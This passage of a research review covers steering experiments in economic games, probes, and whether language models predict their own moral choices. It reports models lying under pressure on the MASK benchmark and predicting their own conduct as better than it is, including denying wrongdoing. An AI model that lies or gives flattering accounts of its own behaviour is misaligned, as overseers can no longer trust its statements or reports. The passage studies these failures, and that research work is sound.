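*Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2026) also altered Llama-3.1-8B's activity in a dictator game, but provides much weaker evidence that this controlled the model's choices. Llama role-played people of different ages and genders, each with $20, so the results are simulated. In some games it could also take money, and in some it would meet the recipient afterwards. In the 571 of 1,000 trials that passed an arithmetic check, it gave either nothing (35%) or half (65%).

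Ma tried to change how much a persona's gender affected giving. He subtracted the average activations for male personas from those for female ones, removed whatever overlapped with age and the other variables, and kept the part that pointed from giving nothing towards giving $10. He then added this vector to Llama's activations at 31 layers and 61 strengths, and ran 1,000 new trials for each combination.

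In 320 combinations (17%), gender significantly affected whether Llama gave anything. Female personas were more likely to give in 315 of these, including cases where the vector pushed the other way. The strength and direction of the push barely correlated with the result (correlation below 0.05). Ma suggests that complex interactions inside the model are responsible.

A simpler explanation is that the pushes had no effect. Before any steering, the odds of giving something were 1.24 times as high for female personas as for male ones, but the difference was not significant. If the true ratio was about 1.2 in every run, the difference would reach significance by chance in about 17% of runs of this size, almost always in favour of female personas, which closely matches the results. The number of trials that passed the arithmetic check also varied about as much as chance predicts (a standard deviation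 of 15.3, compared with an expected 15.4).

One result doesn't fit this explanation. The original run had only 571 passes, compared with an average of 615 after steering. But a real effect would probably depend on the strength or direction of the steering.

Other work suggests that steering can affect larger models. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B in four tasks, including accepting or rejecting offers in the ultimatum game. Steering often changed the model's behaviour more effectively than simply giving it a persona, but the advantage was smaller over prompts with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning.

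### Does the forecast change too?

None of these three studies tested whether steering a model's choices also changes its predictions of what people would choose. Zhang and colleagues' vector might make Llama's own choices less generous without changing those predictions, or it might also make Llama predict less generous choices by people.

Negative steering may have produced the trust-game result by making Llama less inclined to share, or by lowering its prediction of how much the other player would return. Asking Llama to predict that amount would have helped to show which.

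The closest test changed what models represented about another player and measured the effect on the models' own choices. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open-weight models play repeated games against programs that chose between two actions with fixed probabilities. Probes of the models' activations estimated those probabilities more accurately than the models did when asked.

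The researchers then steered the models towards representing a different opponent. This moved their play closer to how they played against such an opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The models' information about the opponent therefore affected their choices, but only weakly. In about 95% of games, the models would have earned more by choosing the best reply to the strategy the probe had decoded.

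This looks like partial separation, but there are other explanations. The direction that Sobotka and colleagues changed may be only one part of how a model represents its opponent. Also, the opponents were programs whose habits the models observed during the game, not people whose conduct the models had learned about in training.

Probes might also reveal better forecasts than those in a model's answers. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct answer and another to predict the model's own answer. The probe for correct answers was right more often than the model. Similarly, when GPT-4 overestimated how much people give, its activations might have contained a more accurate estimate.

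A model can show such a gap without having hidden knowledge. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model's relative preference for "yes" over "no" already ranked the cases well, but its threshold for answering "yes" was misplaced. Four worked examples largely corrected the threshold. If a model's forecasts of giving are each too high by the same amount, subtracting that amount corrects them without a probe.

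#### One direction for many characters

Evidence from role-play suggests that models use some of the same internal mechanisms for different decision-makers. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma-3-27B's task preferences when it had no assigned character. Steering the model in the probe's direction could raise its chance of choosing a particular task from about 1% to 99%.

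The same direction also controlled the model's choices when it played six other characters, changing them from about 5% to 95% on average. One of these characters was evil and had very different preferences. When the model played it, the probe scored harmful tasks above harmless ones, the reverse of its usual ranking. So the direction seems to partly represent what the current character prefers.

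If a model also used this direction to forecast people's choices, steering would change its answers about both itself and them, even if it held different information about each. That would not meet the "changing" criterion, even though the model had not confused people's preferences with its own. But Gilg and colleagues studied characters that the model was playing, not people whose behaviour it was predicting. The sharing was also incomplete, as the probe's scores correlated only 0.24 with the evil character's preferences.

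### When moral value affects other judgments

A model might predict too much generosity because it doesn't fully separate how good an action is from how common it is. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) found that some models similarly confuse moral value with grammar and price.

Researchers wrote sentences about good and bad deeds with different numbers of grammatical mistakes. People's grammar ratings had almost no correlation with their morality ratings (0.05), but for Qwen2.5 7B the correlation was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, and gave 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages.

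Other sentences mentioned an object near the deed, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist. Qwen's ratings of the objects' economic value correlated at 0.73 with its ratings of the deeds' morality, but at only 0.24 with the objects' actual prices. The closed-weight models did not confuse morality with grammar, but some confused it with price. GPT-5.4 nano's economic and moral ratings, for example, correlated at 0.46.

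To test the cause, Cho and colleagues found a moral direction by subtracting the average activations for bad deeds from those for good ones. When they reversed the models' activations along this direction, the models rated grammar and price more accurately, which means moral value had been interfering with those judgments. The models' moral ratings hardly depended on grammar, so the influence was mostly one-way.

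The same method could test whether normative bias makes a model overestimate how much people give. If approval of giving inflates the model's forecasts, suppressing the moral direction should bring them closer to what people actually give. If the model itself also gave less, approval would be a common source of both the forecasts and the model's own choices.

Models also distinguish between kinds of moral concern. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found separable directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity across 14 models. Steering along these directions changed the models' moral judgments. The directions were already present in base models, and post-training altered some of them. Models can therefore learn much about what people approve of before developers train them as assistants. This doesn't show whether they store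 that knowledge separately from knowledge of what people do.

### What a model believes and what it says

Honesty tests provide behavioural evidence that a model's statements can contradict its knowledge. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,500 tests about facts such as the US poverty rate. In each test, one prompt pressures the model to make a false statement, and others are neutral questions about the same fact.

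A model's answer to the neutral questions counted as its belief if it answered consistently. A statement under pressure counted as a lie if it contradicted that belief. A model that repeated a false belief under pressure was inaccurate, but not lying.

Ten prominent models from early 2025 lied in between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of tests. In a larger group of 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60).

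MASK is weaker evidence about what happens inside a model. Its neutral questions show that a model can give a different answer without pressure, but not that it represents that answer while lying. Testing that would require reading the model's activations during the lie. Some of the prompts also ask the model to write false material for a user, so the model may lie because it was told to, as in the experiments on delegated cheating.

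A researcher could easily write a version about human conduct by asking a model for a charity appeal that exaggerates how many people donate, then asking it neutrally for the real figure. If the figures differed, the model would have more accurate knowledge than its appeal suggested. This would show that the model's knowledge is separate from its statements, but not whether that knowledge is separate from its own willingness to give.

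### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would steer a model's own choice and its forecast of human choices separately, and record both each time. The dictator game is the best place to start, because in the trust game a model should send less money when it expects the other player to be less generous, even if its knowledge of people is stored completely apart from its own tendencies.

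The experiment could work as follows:

1. Write several hundred variants of the dictator game, with different sums, recipients and options. Ask the model how much it would give (C) and how much people give on average (F).
2. Make the two answers vary independently. For example, some prompts could tell the model to keep most of its money, and others could report that earlier participants were unusually generous. If C and F always rose together, a probe for one would automatically predict the other.
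3. Train a probe for C on the choice questions and a probe for F on the forecast questions. Test both on games and wordings that they have not seen.
4. Steer along each probe's direction while the model answers each kind of question.

Suppose that the model gives 46% and forecasts 42% before steering, and that the researcher makes each push strong enough to lower its intended target by 20 points. The three explanations predict these results:

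| | After steering the choice: C | After steering the choice: F | After steering the forecast: C | After steering the forecast: F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stores | 26% | 42% | 46% | 22% |
| One shared store | 26% | 22% | 26% | 22% |
| Forecast built half from the model's own choice | 26% | 32% | 46% | 22% |

If the model bases its forecast of human conduct partly on its own choice, steering the choice should change both answers, while steering the forecast should not change the choice. If both answers draw on a shared store, steering either one changes both. A model might also decide what to give by first estimating what people usually give. Steering the forecast would then change the choice, but steering the choice would not change the forecast.

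Real results would probably be less clear, because the two directions may overlap, so that pushing along one also pushes slightly along the other. Researchers could remove the overlap, as Ma did for gender and age, and check whether the effect remains. They would also need to show that each push works on its own target. A push that is meant to change the choice and leaves the forecast unchanged is evidence of separation only if it does change the choice and another push can change the forecast.

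Extra questions would help check whether the vector merely makes certain numbers more likely. The researcher could ask how many of 1,000 people keep everything, since a more selfish forecast should raise that number. She could also ask how many own a bicycle, and that answer should not change. Steering with random vectors of the same size would show how much the answers change when steering has no target.

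A smaller version of the experiment would add one step to Zhang and colleagues' study. They already have a vector that moves Llama's giving towards zero or half, so they could apply it while asking Llama what 1,000 people would do. If the forecast stayed the same, Llama's giving would depend at least partly on activity that its forecast doesn't use. If the forecast changed, the full experiment would still be needed to tell whether Llama uses a shared store for both or projects its own tendencies onto people.

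## Can models predict their own moral choices?

When a language model answers a question about how it would behave, it mostly describes how AI assistants in general behave and makes that behaviour sound better than it is. Training can improve a model's predictions of its own answers, but researchers have shown this only for short, simple answers.

To test self-prediction, a researcher describes a choice and asks the model what it would do. She then presents the same choice in a separate conversation, so the model can't see its prediction and stick to it. She repeats this with many scenarios and compares the predictions with the choices.

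Predictions can match a model's choices at a high rate and still be uninformative. Suppose a model makes the honest choice in 90 of 100 scenarios and predicts honesty in all 100. Its predictions are 90% accurate, but they don't help anyone tell which ten scenarios will make it lie. If it instead predicts a lie in 20 scenarios, including eight of the ten in which it lies, accuracy falls to 86%. But these predictions are useful, because the model lies in 40% of the scenarios where it predicted a lie and in only 2.5% of the others. The correlation between prediction and choice is now 0.5, whereas it is undefined when the prediction never varies.

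A model's predictions of its own choices should beat two baselines. The first baseline is to predict the model's most common choice every time. The second is the predictions of a different model given the same information. If the other model does equally well, the accuracy doesn't come from any special access that a model has to itself.

### Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

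*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test with both baselines. In some questions, a model had to predict whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option in a hypothetical business decision. Many other questions, such as what the second letter of its answer would be, had no moral content. The model had to predict without writing out its reasoning, because that would have let it work out its answer first.

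Before any special training, the models did about as well as always naming the commonest answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained other models on the same examples, to see whether they could learn to predict it equally well:

| Model to predict | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
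|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

More examples would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 of them.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

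Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may compute its answer internally and then extract the property it was asked to predict. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. A moral choice that a model reaches after pages of reasoning would presumably be just as hard to predict.

The self-prediction advantage also disappeared in a test related to honesty, where the task was to predict whether a model would abandon its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5% accuracy.

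*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that differences in training may make each of two models better at predicting itself, even if neither introspects. Binder and colleagues made the comparison in both directions, which rules out one model being the better forecaster overall, but not each model learning its own patterns more easily.

#### Describing a habit from training

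A model might also be able to describe its general tendencies without being able to predict particular answers. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* discusses *Tell me about yourself* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in specific ways, such as writing insecure code. The training examples showed the behavior without describing it, but the models could describe it afterwards, with statements such as "The code I write is insecure".

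To test whether a model can predict its own moral conduct, a researcher could train it to overstate die rolls and then ask whether it reports them honestly. A correct answer would show that the model can describe a strong habit it has just learned. It would be weaker evidence that an ordinary assistant can describe its mixed tendencies, such as lying in some situations and not in others.

### Knowledge of itself or of AI assistants?

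The strictest recent test is *Strangers to Themselves*, which used nine sets of behavioural tests, including the MASK honesty benchmark, and 12 models. The researchers divided each set into different situations and asked the models to predict how often they would behave in a certain way in each one. The correlations show how well the predictions identified the situations in which the behaviour was more common:

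| Basis for the prediction | All nine sets | MASK |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given only a description | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Model asked about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Model asked about "capable AI agents in general", given the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Other models' actual behaviour, averaged | 0.53 | 0.73 |

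Models made better predictions when they saw the questions, but asking them to predict what "you" would do didn't help. On MASK, the best predictor of when a model would lie was when other models lied. The last row mainly measures how alike the models are, so it isn't a fair target for every test. The third row is a more informative comparison because the same model answers with the same information and only the subject of the prediction changes.

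On the six sets where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models predicted lower rates when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. The difference was 15 percentage points when they had only a description and 9 points when they had the exact questions. In one set, which tested harmful conduct under pressure, the models almost uniformly denied that they would do anything wrong. Their predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.06 with their behaviour, compared with 0.43 when they answered the same questions about AI agents in general.

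The self-reports of three leading 2026 models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) were about as accurate as those of smaller models, although the results don't rule out a small improvement.

The researchers also repeated Binder and colleagues' kind of training. It improved predictions of the behaviour in the training examples but changed that behaviour, so a model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before the training. The gains did not carry over broadly to other tests. The researchers suggest that a model can predict a single answer more easily than its rate of lying across hundreds of situations, because only the single answer comes from one pass through the model.

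### Moral dilemmas and economic games

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion by testing predictions about particular dilemmas. A model reasoned through each dilemma ten times, and the share of times it chose each action was the target for its predictions. The model also gave instant answers, in some choosing an action and in others predicting what it would choose after reasoning. Suppose a model chooses to tell a painful truth in 80% of its reasoned answers but 40% of its instant choices. If it predicts 70%, its prediction is much closer to its reasoned answers than its instant choices are.

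GPT-5.2 showed this pattern clearly. Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have access to their long-term behaviour, but asking a model about its later choices may just make it answer more carefully. Their analysis of Qwen3-32B fits this explanation. The model drew on more parts of the dilemma when it predicted its eventual choice than when it chose immediately, and the researchers themselves think that predicting leads to a broader analysis. A useful control would be to ask the model what a careful person would choose after thinking. If that answer matched the model's reasoned choice as well as its own prediction did, the improvement would not depend on self-knowledge.

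Few researchers seem to have tested self-prediction in economic games. The closest study, *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026), asked 20 models what fraction of the money another player would return in a trust game. The researchers fed the answers back to the models until their expectations settled. Those expectations predicted the models' own returns better than data from human trust games did. A model's forecast of other players can therefore help predict its own choice, perhaps because it projects its own tendencies onto them or because one bias affects both answers.

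*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to questions, then used the estimates to predict their choices in the last round of several games. The last round gives the clearest comparison because there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models earned for themselves. Errors about the other player's earnings and environmental outcomes varied by game and model.

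### A wrong prediction or a broken principle?

A model can predict its own conduct correctly and still act against its moral judgment. Suppose again that it has rolled a two and earns more by reporting a higher number:

| Is overstating the roll wrong? | What would you report? | Actual report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Two | Six | Wrong prediction and broken principle |
| Yes | Six | Six | Correct prediction, broken principle |
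| No | Six | Two | Wrong prediction, no broken principle |

Studies don't always separate the three columns. In the crime-reporting experiment, models nearly always answered yes to "Do you report it in that situation?" *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* treats this answer as the model's decision but also classifies it as a "behavioral intention". The models had no real crime to report and no way to report one, so their answers could equally be untested self-predictions. A researcher could test them by giving a model evidence of a padded expense claim while it was doing a company's accounts and seeing whether it told anyone.

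*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* found a gap between models' self-described and actual altruism, but the comparison has a similar problem. The self-descriptions come from a personality questionnaire, on which the models averaged 5.65 out of 7. Rescaling that score to 77.5% doesn't make it a prediction that they will choose the altruistic option 77.5% of the time.

The measure of actual altruism depends on the options the models are given. In a pilot with selfish, balanced and altruistic options, every model chose the balanced one every time, so the researcher removed it. The prompts also asked models to advise a friend, and one asked whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help. A model that recommends waiting may be giving sensible safety advice, but the scoring counts it as selfish.

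#### Stated values and choices

Models' answers to questions about their general values are a poor guide to what they choose. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ranked 16 values by having GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet compare them in pairs, then inferred a second ranking from each model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. The two rankings had a slightly negative correlation, at −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. For both models, privacy ranked 14th in the direct comparisons and first in the ranking inferred from their choices.

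These correlations depend heavily on which answers the researcher allows. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) used the same dilemmas with 24 models but let them answer "depends" or "equal preference" when comparing values. Leaving out those answers raised the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B from about 0.2 to about 0.7, so much of the apparent inconsistency came from forcing the model to rank values when it had no clear preference between them. But when the models could also answer "depends" in the dilemmas, many rarely made a definite choice, and the correlations fell to around zero or below.

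Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own ranking of values before presenting the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the model's choices closer to the ranking, and it made the match worse for the Claude models.

People's stated values also predict their choices poorly. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 people a standard questionnaire about values such as benevolence, security and power, followed by realistic scenarios based on Reddit posts. The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. But the models' choices in the scenarios correlated with each other at 0.99 or higher. Another model's choices would therefore predict which values a model favours much better than its own questionnaire answers would.

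#### High-minded reasons for ordinary choices

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of 13 models with the reasons they gave. It used six classic dilemmas, including whether to steal food, and classified more than 600 responses by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. The lowest stages appeal to punishment and self-interest, the middle ones to social expectations and rules, and the highest two to abstract principles such as universal rights. The models' reasons fell into the highest two stages 86% of the time, compared with about 20% for people.

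The models' reasons generally matched their choices, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models regularly gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers considered more typical of the middle stages. The mismatch was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest for DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B.

Assigning a stage to a choice is questionable, because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons. Someone can refuse to steal food because she fears prison or because she believes in a universal right to property. A mismatch between the stage of a model's reasons and the stage assigned to its choice may therefore reflect how the researchers classified the choice. Even a real mismatch would not mean the model mispredicted its choice, because it gave its reasons along with the choice and never had to predict it.

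### Predicting simulated people

In an early experiment, a model predicted the behaviour of characters that it also played. In *Automated Social Science*, Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate people bargaining over a mug, attending a bail hearing, interviewing for a job and bidding at an auction. They varied details such as the buyer's budget or the defendant's remorse and measured how much each changed the outcome. They then described the experiments to GPT-4 and asked it to predict the effects.

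GPT-4 usually predicted the direction of the effects correctly, but it overestimated 10 of the 12, and its predictions were on average 13.2 times too large. One or two effects close to zero can greatly inflate an average like this. If GPT-4 had predicted eleven effects at twice their real size and one at 136 times, the average would be about the same. Several of the details, including the job candidate's height, had no detectable effect in the simulations, so the typical exaggeration may have been much smaller than 13.2 times.

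GPT-4's predictions of individual auction prices were also poor, but the mean squared error fell to about a sixth of its earlier value when Manning and colleagues gave the model the effects measured in the other auctions. GPT-4 could use information about its characters' behaviour but couldn't produce it just by reasoning about the experiment. This result is from 2024 and concerns simulated people, so it is weak evidence of how well current models predict their own choices.

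### Why self-predictions fail

One likely reason is that a model goes through different steps when it predicts a choice than when it makes one. GPT-4o, for example, cooperated much less in the public goods game when it reasoned first, so a prediction that fits its direct answers would badly overestimate how much it cooperates after reasoning. The problem is probably worse for a model working as an agent, because its choice may depend on documents and messages it hasn't seen when it makes the prediction.

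Choices also vary with wording, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. If a model reports a die roll honestly under eight of ten equivalent wordings and a researcher picks one at random, even a predictor who knows this rate will be right only 80% of the time. When Gu, Wang and Han (2025) replaced general questions with specific scenarios in *Alignment Revisited*, the probability that a model followed a given principle changed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

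Some of those shifts aren't inconsistencies, though. One general question has the model predict whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, while the matching scenario has it simulate one person, Peter, who must choose between Veronica and Flora.

A model asked to predict its own choices may also describe what an ideal assistant would do. Developers reward models for expressing good values, and the training text contains many descriptions of how AI assistants should behave, but neither does much to teach a model about its own lapses. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) found a hint of this in 39 older models. When asked directly about using personal data without consent to benefit society, the models tended to agree with it less than their choices from restricted sets of answers implied. However, both measures were survey answers, and only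 seven of the models chose consistently enough to pass the paper's main test for stable preferences.

When a model gives a flattering answer about its own conduct, it is hard to tell whether it knows the answer is wrong. *Strangers to Themselves* tried a method from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which respondents say only how many statements on a list are true, so someone who has cheated can count that statement without admitting to it. If the models had been hiding accurate knowledge of their behaviour, the totals should have revealed some of it, but they did no better than direct questions. This suggests that the models don't know how they will behave, although the paper says its tests can't fully rule out deliberate misreporting.
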